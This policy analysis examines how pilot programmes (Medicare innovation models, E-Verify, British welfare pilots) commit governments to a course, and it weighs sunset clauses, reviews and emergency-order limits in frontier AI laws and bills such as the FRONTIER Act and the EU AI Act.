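Consent also makes a pilot less informative, because volunteers differ from other people. The same problem affects any scheme that firms must apply to join, such as Utah's AI programme. Random selection without consent avoids it and gives everyone the same chance of being chosen. Finland passed a special law for such a trial in December 2016. From January 2017 it paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month whether or not they found work, and they could not opt out. In the main year of the evaluation, the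 recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group. However, the government tightened the ordinary benefit rules during that year, which affected the two groups differently and made the result harder to interpret. The payments stopped at the end of 2018, as planned.

Some British officials and ministers interviewed by Jowell's panel thought it unfair to give a benefit to randomly chosen people and deny it to their neighbours. Jowell replied that medical researchers do this even when lives may be at stake. He conceded the comparison is imperfect, because doctors run a trial only if they don't know whether the treatment helps, whereas a cash payment is an obvious advantage. But he saw no ethical difference between favouring random individuals and favouring random areas, which British governments were more willing to do.

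### How British pilots went wrong

The review gathered information on 123 past and planned pilots. Politicians' timetables often clashed with researchers'. The New Deal for Lone Parents expanded to new and repeat claimants throughout Britain in April 1998, less than a year after it began. Its evaluators later reported that the number of lone parents on the main benefit was 3.3 percent lower after 18 months than it would otherwise have been. This evidence could still help to improve the scheme, but it came too late to inform the decision to expand.

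Pressure to expand can also come from people outside a pilot. In September 1999 the government began paying teenagers from low-income families in 15 local education authorities to stay in education. Members of Parliament from neighbouring constituencies wanted the payments for their own areas, and the pilot later spread to another 41 authorities. The evaluation found that more teenagers stayed on, so the early expansion did no obvious harm, but the MPs would probably have asked for the payments whatever it found.

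Another pilot, Earnings Top-Up, supplemented the wages of low-paid workers without children from 1996. Officials chose test areas with high unemployment and many low-paid vacancies, where they expected the largest effect. A new government then introduced a national minimum wage, which lifted the pay of some young participants above the limit for the supplement. The government also preferred other ways of helping low-paid workers, so it did not extend the scheme. The pilot had left ministers free to decide whether to extend it, but the change of government influenced the decision more than the evidence did.

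Even a randomised trial of services that work may find little difference between the two groups if both end up receiving similar treatment. In GAIN, an American welfare-to-work programme, only around half of the people assigned to the programme received it, while around half of the comparison group received at least part of what it offered. The risk grows when governments run many pilots at once, because they can run out of places where no other trial is under way.

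Some schemes that governments call pilots are not meant to test anything. PIRU, a British health-policy research unit, lists other purposes, such as starting local change early or showing others how to carry out a policy. These purposes may be sensible, but a government that runs a pilot for them has already chosen the policy.

### Seventy Medicare models

In 2010 the US Congress created the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation to test new ways of paying for and delivering health care. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people 65 and older and some younger people with disabilities. The center calls its pilots models, and Congress gave it $10 billion a decade to run them.

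Congress also wrote a decision rule into the law, according to the Government Accountability Office's *CMS Innovation Center* (2026). The center must change or end a model unless it finds that the model cuts spending without reducing quality, or improves quality without raising spending. It can expand a model only if it expects the expanded version to meet the same test and determines that patients would not lose benefits. Medicare's chief actuary must also certify that expansion would not increase net spending. Officials in the actuary's office said they certify a model if they see a 90 to 95 percent likelihood of savings.

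By January 2025 the center had tested 70 models, and four had met the test for expansion:

| Model | Certified | Estimated net saving in the test | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of doctors and hospitals that share savings and losses | 2015 | $0.3 billion in two years | Ended in 2016, with some features moved into a permanent programme |
| Diabetes prevention classes | 2016 | $0.01 billion in three years | No evidence of savings after expansion |
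| Approval before repeated non-emergency ambulance trips | 2018 | $1.1 billion in five years | Nationwide by August 2022 |
| Payments to home health agencies based on performance | 2020 | $0.9 billion in five years | Expanded version began in 2023 |

The Congressional Budget Office (2023) estimated that the center had increased federal spending by $5.4 billion from 2011 to 2020. The method it used when the law passed would have predicted a saving of $2.8 billion. It estimated that the certified models saved $2.6 billion and the others cost $8.0 billion. For the second decade, it projected a further net cost of $1.3 billion, compared with savings of $77.5 billion under its old method. These figures leave out any improvement in the quality of care, and any savings that Medicare's permanent programmes made by using lessons from the models.

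The chairman of the House Budget Committee called the share of models that had been expanded "a failure", and another Republican introduced a bill to abolish the center, according to the National Law Review. But a low share is a poor reason to condemn a system of pilots. Jowell counts a pilot that exposes a bad policy as a success, since it may prevent a more expensive mistake. A better criticism is that $8 billion was a lot to pay for what the models taught, because many were designed in ways that made their results hard to use.

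CMS, the center's parent agency, argues that the count of four understates the center's influence. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) cites model features that spread through legislation, permanent Medicare rules and successor models. Some of these features may be improvements, but features can spread in these ways without first satisfying the actuary.

The Congressional Budget Office examined 49 models with published evaluations and found that six had produced statistically significant savings. If none of the 49 had worked, about one would still have appeared to succeed by chance at a 5 percent significance threshold. A government that expands the pilots with the best results should therefore expect some of them to perform worse than their pilot results suggested.

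### Why results may not carry over

Nearly all the center's models let hospitals and doctors choose whether to join. Suppose Medicare covers whatever an operation costs, which is $18,000 at half of all hospitals and $22,000 at the other half. A pilot then offers a fixed price of $19,500. If every hospital must join, Medicare saves an average of $500 per operation. If hospitals can choose, only the cheaper half will join, and Medicare will pay $1,500 more for each of their operations, even though no hospital has changed how it treats patients.

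The Congressional Budget Office adds that participants who lose money can leave, and that the center may offer better terms to keep them. Two of the center's more successful models gave providers less choice. The home health model covered all eligible agencies in nine states, and the ambulance model applied across whole states. In January 2025, 22 of the 24 active models were still voluntary, but the center has since begun making some new ones compulsory, according to *CMS Innovation Center's direction in 2026*, from Becker's.

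Pilots also tend to start where they are likely to succeed. The ambulance model began in three states with high use and many improper payments, so there was more waste to remove there than elsewhere.

The economist Hunt Allcott measured this kind of bias in 2015, using 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme that covered 8.6 million households. The company Opower ran the programme, which sent households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott used detailed records from the first ten sites to predict the effect at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. Utilities in more environmentalist areas had been more likely to adopt the letters, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also started with heavy users, who had more energy to save. Each early trial could be right about its own site, but combining them did not remove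 the bias because the early sites differed from later ones in the same direction.

People may also behave differently if they know a scheme will end. When the US government tested a guaranteed income in Seattle and Denver in the 1970s, it promised payments to some families for three years and to others for five. The families with the longer guarantee generally reduced their working hours by more. A short pilot could therefore underestimate the effect of a permanent guarantee. A temporary scheme can also lead to an overestimate, as in Gersen's example of firms that rush to use a tax benefit before it expires.

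### How E-Verify grew

E-Verify is a US government system that employers use to check whether new employees may legally work. In 1996 Congress created three pilots for such checks, two of which the government later discontinued, according to the Migration Policy Institute. The third, then called the Basic Pilot, began in November 1997 in the five states with the most unauthorised immigrants and was due to end in November 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification*. (E-Verify's *History and Milestones* gives six initial states.)

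Employers enter a new employee's details online, and the system compares them with government records. If the details don't match, the employee can contest the result and has eight working days to contact the relevant agency.

Congress appears to have first extended the pilot in 2002, after its planned end date, judging from the acts listed in OMB.report's copy of a government filing, *E-Verify Program*. That year, independent evaluators advised that the pilot was not ready for larger-scale use. Congress extended it again in 2003, and it became available nationwide in December 2004.

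Other rules then began to depend on E-Verify. Federal agencies had to use it for their own hiring from October 2007. From 2008, foreign science and engineering graduates could extend their work permission only if their employer used it, and from 2009 some farm workers could change jobs sooner if their new employer did. Many federal contracts made it compulsory from September 2009. States added their own requirements. Arizona made nearly all employers use it from 2008, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in 2011. In 2023 Florida required it of private employers with at least 25 employees.

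| | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Employers enrolled | 5,272 (January 2006) | 779,722 (April 2018) |
| Hiring sites | 22,710 (January 2006) | More than 2.5 million (April 2018) |
| Checks per year | 3.3 million (2007) | 34.9 million (2017) |

E-Verify's growth did not depend on proof that it could detect unauthorised workers. In 2009 its evaluators estimated that it wrongly cleared about 54 percent of the unauthorised workers it checked, mainly because they used other people's genuine details. Later improvements may have reduced this figure, but the main decisions to expand the system came before them.

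The growth of E-Verify does not prove lock-in either, since many employers joined voluntarily and presumably found the checks useful. Better evidence comes from the government shutdown that began in December 2018, when the system was offline for about five weeks. Employers could not run checks that other laws required of them, and the government had to suspend its deadlines. Congress also considered several bills to replace it with a permanent system, compulsory for all employers, but modelled the new system on E-Verify, so much of the pilot's design would have remained.

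### When a pilot preserves choice

A pilot preserves choice if the government can end it without breaking arrangements that people have built around it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments Regarding New and Existing Payment Models* (2025) describes the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation's March 2025 announcement that it would end several models early. The law bars providers from challenging such a decision in court, which makes models easier to end. But ending a model early can lose the evidence it would have produced, so easy termination is useful only if the center doesn't stop models for reasons unrelated to their performance.

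The contrast with E-Verify is somewhat unfair, because a payment contract is easier to end than a database on which other laws rely. But Congress could have treated E-Verify more like a Medicare model by forbidding agencies to require the pilot for contracts or visas until evaluators had reported and the system had met a stated standard of accuracy. States might still have passed mandates, unless Congress had barred those as well. Congress could also have kept the alternatives going long enough to compare them, because legislators cannot learn from a pilot of one design whether another would work better.

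Stockholm switched off its congestion charge several weeks before the vote on whether to make it permanent, which left the choice somewhat more open. Residents could compare the city with and without the charge, and bringing it back required a new decision. A pause like this can't remove any lasting effects of the trial, and it is harder when people depend on a benefit for their income. In that case, the government could keep paying existing participants but admit nobody new until it has considered the results.

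A pilot starts to commit the government when its survival no longer depends on its results. Neighbouring areas may demand the same benefit, or ministers may have staked their reputations on success. A stated test is still useful then, because it gives ministers a reason to refuse to expand the pilot. The test has to come early, because ending a pilot becomes more disruptive as it grows. If Congress had ended E-Verify in January 2006, it would have disrupted about 5,000 employers, compared with nearly 780,000 by April 2018.

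## Expiry and review in laws and bills on frontier AI

Most laws on frontier AI require reviews but have no end date. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives released a draft bill that would have ended most of its own rules for AI developers after three years, but the bill that followed seven weeks later had no such limit.

The table shows the position in early December 2026. Only the laws are binding, as Congress would still have to pass the draft and the bill. If a government set up a body by its own decision, it can close that body without legislators' approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. Preemption means that US federal law displaces state law.

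| Status | Instrument | What expires, and when | Who reviews | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | EU AI Act (2024) | Some powers to change details, August 2029 | European Commission, mainly in 2028 and 2029 | The law stays and the powers continue for five years |
| Law | California's SB 53 (2025) | Nothing | State technology department, yearly from January 2027 | The law stays |
| Law | New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Nothing | State oversight office, in yearly reports | The law stays |
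| Passed by the legislature | Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | No end date reported | Outside auditors, who check developers | The law stays |
| Law | Utah's AI Policy Act (2024) | State AI office and trial programme, July 2027 | The office, in yearly reports | Both end |
| Draft | Great American AI Act (June 2026) | CAISI's statutory basis, developers' duties, auditor licensing and preemption, three years after enactment | CAISI's director, yearly from 2028 | Federal duties end and states regain their powers |
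| Bill | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Emergency orders, after 45 or 90 days | Commerce Department, and Congress's audit office on the market for auditors | The order ends but the law stays |
| Executive decision | CAISI today | Nothing | No review set by statute | The office continues |
| Executive decision | UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | No review set by statute | The institute continues |
| UN resolution | Scientific panel on AI | Members' terms, after three years | General Assembly, from September 2027 | Seats fall vacant but the panel stays |

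### The June draft

In the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed rules for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to hire an auditor, licensed by CAISI, to check every six months whether its precautions were adequate. States could no longer regulate the development of AI models but could still regulate how people use them.

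Under the draft, the companies' duties, the licensing of auditors, the preemption of state laws and the section that gives CAISI a basis in statute would all end three years after enactment. The draft adds that Congress may reauthorise each provision before that date, except in CAISI's case. This difference hardly matters, because Congress can always extend a law before it expires. But the provisions depend on one another, so if Congress renewed the audits and let CAISI's section end, it would be unclear who could license the auditors.

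If the draft became law on 1 January 2027, companies would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, so the first round of audits could come as late as January 2028. Three more rounds would follow before the rules ended on 1 January 2030. CAISI's director would report to Congress every year on safety incidents, outdated definitions and gaps in the law. But the first report would be due on 1 January 2028, when the audits had barely begun, and the third on the day the rules expired. Legislators debating renewal during 2029 would have only one report based on a full year of audits, written by the official who ran the system.

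The draft also leaves unclear what happens to some duties and protections after the section expires. Companies and auditors would have to keep audit records for five years, but the section requiring this would last only three. Licensed auditors would be immune from most lawsuits over disasters caused by models they had checked, but an auditor who signed a report in the second year could not be sure of that protection in the fourth. A general federal statute does preserve penalties for violations committed before a temporary law expires, so companies could not escape fines by waiting for the section to lapse. Colorado's sunset law, by contrast, gives a terminated agency a year to wind up its affairs.

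Protection for whistleblowers has no end date, but it covers employees who report violations of federal law on AI, so it would protect fewer of them once the main duties had lapsed. If a company abandoned its safety framework in the fourth year, an employee who reported this might not be reporting a violation of federal law.

CAISI would probably stay open if its section expired, since it exists today without a statute of its own and the commerce secretary could presumably keep it running. But it would lose the section's powers to charge fees and to hire experts at special rates of pay. The draft also authorises $100 million a year for CAISI in the fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Unlike many of the expired authorisations that the Congressional Budget Office counts, this one would end at about the same time as the enabling law.

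The *Section-by-Section Summary* by Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions the draft's three-year limit only for preemption. A legislator who relied on it would not have known that the audits and transparency duties were temporary too. The draft would also extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, an existing law that most legislators supported, by ten years to 2035, compared with three years for the new system.

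### Objections from both sides

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed much of the draft but objected that most of its governance structure would wind down after three years. It thought a system meant to guide the industry for years would be vulnerable to changing politics, and that failing to renew it could erase any progress it had made.

The timetable supports this objection as far as the audits are concerned. A third of the law's term could pass before the first audit, and a firm thinking of becoming a licensed auditor could count on only about four rounds of work. The objection is weaker for CAISI, which would have three years of statutory protection that it now lacks.

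On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states urged Congress to reject the draft's preemption provision, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). They argued that it would freeze many state laws and limit what legislators could do while the technology was changing rapidly. They also said that the draft would override state protections without replacing them, and that companies would use it to challenge laws in court that it was never meant to affect.

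The complaint about missing replacements is partly right. The draft would replace state rules on catastrophic risk with similar federal ones, but it has no equivalent for state laws on, say, training models with copyrighted work. The worry about lawsuits is also reasonable, because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, many state laws do not separate developing a model from using it. A state could probably still regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public, but a chatbot law that required changes to a model's training might count as regulating development. If the courts took two years to settle what counts as development, most of the preemption period would be over.

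A group of organisations raised a more basic objection in *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, arguing that the ban on state regulation was the central part of the proposal. They supported the draft's provisions on standards, training and transparency, but said Congress could pass these on their own merits.

The proposed period of preemption has shrunk with each attempt. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and negotiators cut it to five years before the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The June draft cut the period to three years and covered far fewer laws. Even so, many observers thought the draft unlikely to get through committee or the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Some of the opposition came from industry, so preemption was not the only obstacle. But the shorter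 period did not satisfy the state legislators, which fits Underhill and Ayres's finding that an end date seldom turns opponents into supporters.

The draft differs from an ordinary sunset clause because a lapse would not leave companies unregulated. States could normally enforce their own laws again, provided they had not repealed them. Companies that wanted one national rule would therefore lose it, and people who wanted federal audits would lose those. This could encourage both sides to negotiate a renewal. Because the parts would all expire together, it could also lead each side to hold up the part that the other wanted most.

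### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors dropped the three-year limits when they turned the section on frontier models into a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026) would give oversight of developers to a new under secretary of commerce. Neither the bill as a whole nor its preemption section has an end date, and only the June draft limits preemption to three years.

Preemption in the FRONTIER Act is permanent but narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On its own, the word "new" might seem to exempt existing obligations, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill states that the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A court might have to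 decide which reading is right.

The bill puts time limits on emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, comes first and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer asks on day 10 and the decision comes on day 40, the secretary has five days left to issue a final order.

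A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. To keep a model suspended for a whole year, the secretary would have to make findings by day 45 and by about days 135, 225 and 315.

The bill forbids a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts are materially different, so the secretary could not reissue an order just because it had lapsed. The secretary must also lift an order early if the danger has passed, and must answer within 14 days when a developer asks for an order to be lifted.

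Congress would receive notice of each order within three days but would not vote on it. The secretary who issued the order would decide whether to renew it, subject to review by a federal court. If the secretary did nothing, the developer could resume work even if the danger remained. The power to issue orders would itself be permanent.

These limits would also apply to some actions the government can now take in other ways. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic announced on 12 June 2026 that an export control directive had barred foreign nationals from using two of its newest models. The company found the directive so complicated to apply that it suspended access for everyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. Export controls based on other dangers would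 presumably remain possible.

The bill replaces the general expiry date with several narrower reviews. The under secretary would review the rules for companies' frameworks every year, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether there were enough auditors and whether they were independent of the industry. At least every two years, the under secretary would review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies the law covers.

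When reviewing the thresholds, the under secretary may raise them but not lower them. If better methods allowed companies to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover those models. The June draft required CAISI's director to recommend changes to the definitions in either direction and to identify gaps in the law. The equivalent yearly report in the FRONTIER Act covers only incidents. The sponsors removed the date that would have forced Congress to reconsider the law and much of the advice that would have helped it do so.

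### Prospects in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. Any successor will go before a new Congress, for which Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections.

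*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

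An end date for preemption would matter less under this version, because states could always go further than Congress. Courts might still have to decide which law was stricter. The June draft set fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that they do not clearly limit the total for a single day. Either approach could be harsher, depending on how long a violation lasted and how many violations a court counted.

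Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass most legislation, because they lack the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. If Congress brought back the three-year limit and the parties remained divided when it expired, a renewal would also need votes from both parties.

Some rival bills would tie expiry to an event instead of a date. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public from AI risks, according to Crowell & Moring. If Congress never created the agency, the pause would continue, so inaction would favour people who want to stop development, whereas under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders it favours the developer.

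### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, such as those of a frontier model and a large developer. From that date, the state's emergency services office must also publish yearly summaries of safety incidents. Neither duty includes assessing whether the law has made a disaster less likely.

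New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must publish yearly reports and can write detailed rules. If Congress preempted these laws early in 2027, as the June draft would have done, California would have about a year of experience with its law and New York almost none.

Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared it with the June draft, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors listed it among state statutes in July. It requires large developers to undergo independent audits. The audits could provide good evidence about how developers behave, but auditors would have no duty to say whether the law set the right requirements.

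Virginia's legislators considered a licensing system for auditors like the one in the June draft, but decided to study the idea first. The law they passed in 2026 directs a state commission to examine how such a system might develop. This postpones the risk of lock-in along with the institution, but the commission will have no audits of its own to learn from.

Utah wrote an end date into its AI Policy Act of 2024, which created a state AI office and a trial programme. Companies in the programme can test a product for a year, with a possible one-year extension, while the state relaxes some of the usual penalties. The office reports to legislators every year on what it has learned. Most of this concerns products built with AI, not the development of frontier models.

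Utah's original expiry date is the only one in the table that has passed. The act was to end on 1 May 2025, a year after it took effect, but in March 2025 the legislature moved the date to 1 July 2027. Legislators cannot have had much evidence from the trials, since the act had been in force for less than a year. In the same session, however, they reconsidered the act's content and used a separate bill to narrow the duty to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI. The next decision should be better informed, because companies will have had time to complete their trials.

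### The EU AI Act

The European Commission set up its AI Office, which supervises the providers of general-purpose models, by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act, adopted later that year, gave the office legal tasks. Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the office by 2 August 2028, including whether it has enough powers and resources and whether to upgrade it. The Commission will be assessing part of itself. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so the evaluation can draw on at most two years of full enforcement.

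The European Commission must report on the EU AI Act as a whole by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. It has to consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce the act, and to propose amendments where appropriate. It must also check every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses.

EU legislators have already amended the act, before its main evaluations. Changes that took effect in July 2026 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Under the act's original review timetable, evaluators in August 2028 would have about eight months of experience with some of these duties and none with others. That date, which looked reasonable in 2024, may now be too early to learn much about them.

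The AI Act lets the Commission change certain details of the law, including the amount of computing power above which the act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. This power lasts for five years from August 2024, and the Commission must report on it nine months before the period ends. It then continues for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments votes to object. This is almost the reverse of a sunset clause, under which opponents of renewal would only have to block a vote to extend the power.

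### Bodies that rest on executive decision

The US Commerce Department founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. The British government set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, also as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it in February 2025. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. The Labour government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models but had not introduced a bill by September 2026.

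Ministers in both countries shifted the emphasis of these bodies from safety towards security without asking legislators. Such bodies are therefore easy to redirect or close, but nobody has to review their future by a fixed date. Parliament or Congress can hold an inquiry at any time, but neither has to. The June 2026 executive order described by the Future of Privacy Forum also rests on executive decision alone. Under it, some developers would voluntarily share models with the government for testing before release.

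The United Nations General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI by a resolution in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years and publish a yearly report that summarises research on AI, but they can't regulate anyone. The panel does not expire when their terms end. The General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the broader agreement that called for the panel, in the session that begins in September 2027, about halfway through the first members' terms.

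## Choosing a clause for a body that oversees frontier AI

No regulator of frontier AI has reached an end date, so legislators choosing a clause have to reason from other institutions. Past renewals and lapses are good evidence of how legislatures handle end dates, but claims about how AI companies and their regulators would respond to one are mostly inference.

### Why set an end date?

The first design is likely to be wrong, because legislators have to write rules around measurements that nobody has worked out yet. In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined what each part would need to work. The plan would require companies to evaluate their models for severe risks, but it doesn't define a severe risk. It also covers loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development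 of their successors, and there is no accepted way to measure either. Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting critical cyber incidents. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

Rules based on what people can already measure, such as a threshold for the computing power used in training, may become outdated. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that more efficient algorithms make such a threshold less effective, and that further training after the main run can change what a model can do while using too little computing power to cross it. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a company could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. De Mooy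 also thinks that reviewing one model at a time misses the risks from AI agents that call on one another and share tools and data.

Another worry is that improvised procedures will become permanent. The June 2026 executive order on sharing models with the government required a group led by the National Security Agency to design the process, with access for up to thirty days before release. By early August, according to De Mooy, the process was running informally. About 100 organisations had early access to models, and the government had not published the criteria for choosing them. She fears that the process will become the permanent structure of AI oversight, much as E-Verify grew once other rules depended on it. A sunset clause can't yet limit the process because no statute governs it. Congress would first have to give it a legal basis, and could then attach an end date as a condition.

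### What an end date could cost

The most serious risk is a lapse at a bad moment. Legislators can avoid an expiry date that coincides with a budget deadline, as the cyber sharing law's did, but they can't know whether an AI disaster will happen a month before it.

Recruitment would probably suffer too. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI governance proposals and found that most treated skilled people as important to success. An engineer who could work for an AI company may not want to join an office that could close in three years. Existing staff would have more reason to leave as the date approached, just when legislators were judging the office's work.

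Developers might also wait for the regulator to close. Suppose that 30 months into its three-year term, a regulator orders a company to improve its security, and the company's appeal takes nine months. The regulator would close before the court ruled. Waiting would work better against orders about future conduct, like this one, than against fines for earlier violations, which generally still apply after a lapse.

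Each renewal would bring back well-funded opponents, and Coffee's warning that public attention fades faster than an industry's applies here too. AI companies also control much of the evidence that legislators would need. In 2026 the developer Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a founding law could require companies to show such evidence to official reviewers in confidence.

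Some companies may want the regulator to survive. OpenAI's plan calls for a stronger CAISI and for federal law to displace state law, so a company that agreed with the plan would have a reason to support renewal. The company might still use the renewal debate to ask for milder rules.

### How long should the interval be?

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR measures length by how long the task takes people. On its original plot, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the horizon would double nine times in three years. If the best models could handle one-hour tasks when a law passed, their successors would handle 512-hour tasks, or about 13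 working weeks, when it expired three years later.

The doubling time looks fairly solid as a description of METR's data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. Even a 10 percent change makes a large difference over three years. Tasks would become about 1,000 times longer with a doubling time of 3.6 months, but about 290 times longer with one of 4.4 months. The trend could also change, and if the doubling time lengthened to eight months, tasks would become only about 23 times longer.

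Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the new pace held, a three-year term would contain as much progress as about six years at the old pace, with a range of about four to nine. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion, and a legislature that based a three-year term on the expected pace of progress would need a forecast three times as long.

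The time horizon can't set a date by itself, because it depends mostly on tasks that a computer can mark. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that show faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR has begun to add tasks that require judgement, and in one it asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

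AI models handle much shorter tasks in everyday work than benchmarks suggest. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the tasks they complete 80 percent of the time would take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives figures 33 and 41 times as high. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, who may take up to ten times as long as a specialist. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave a threefold or fourfold difference, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. In a breakdown by type of work, the rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 35 percent for launching them.

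Even a perfect forecast of these abilities wouldn't show when a law will become outdated. A duty to report serious incidents could still make sense after nine doublings, while a computing threshold might no longer be useful after two. Different parts of the same law may therefore need different intervals.

Short intervals carry their own risk, because each renewal is another chance to miss the deadline. Suppose each renewal has a 10 percent chance of ending in a lapse, whatever happened at the others. The probability of no lapse in *n* renewals is then 0.9ⁿ. The 10 percent is illustrative, but it shows how the risk accumulates over twelve years:

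| Interval | Doublings between decisions | Growth in task length | Renewals in twelve years | Chance of at least one lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 | 8 times | 12 | 72% |
| Three years | 9 | 512 times | 4 | 34% |
| Six years | 18 | 262,144 times | 2 | 19% |

The table probably overstates the risk of annual renewal, which can be much easier than passing a statute, as it is for the UK's Armed Forces Act. If an annual renewal had only a 1 percent chance of failure, the risk over twelve years would be about 11 percent, lower than for the two six-yearly renewals in the table. Renewals also aren't independent, because a legislature too divided to meet one deadline may well miss the next. Lapses would therefore tend to cluster, making at least one lapse less likely than the table shows but a series of them more likely.

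The two pressures conflict only if the law sets the same date for reviewing the body and for deciding whether it survives. A law could require a review every year and put the body's existence to a vote rarely or never.

### Four designs in three situations

Legislators could set the whole body to expire, as the June draft would have done with CAISI's statutory basis. They could create a permanent body with some powers that expire, like the FDA's authority to collect user fees. They could also require regular reviews of a permanent body, each followed by a guaranteed vote in the legislature, with the existing rules staying in force if the vote failed. Or an event could trigger a review, such as a serious incident or a model reaching a stated level of ability.

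Nobody has tested these designs on a regulator of frontier AI, so the results in this table are inferences:

| Design | Deadlock after a serious incident | Capture by industry | Obsolete mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body expires | It closes or lives on short extensions | Companies help to renew a weak body and oppose a strong one | It ends, along with any useful parts |
| Permanent body, expiring powers | Staff stay but may lose the power to compel | Companies bargain over each power | Old powers end and staff can take on new work |
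| Permanent body, review and guaranteed vote | It continues under the old rules | Critics get a vote but have to win it | Old rules stay unless a majority changes them |
| Triggered review | Review starts in the middle of the crisis | Probably no review | Review starts only if the founders chose the right trigger |

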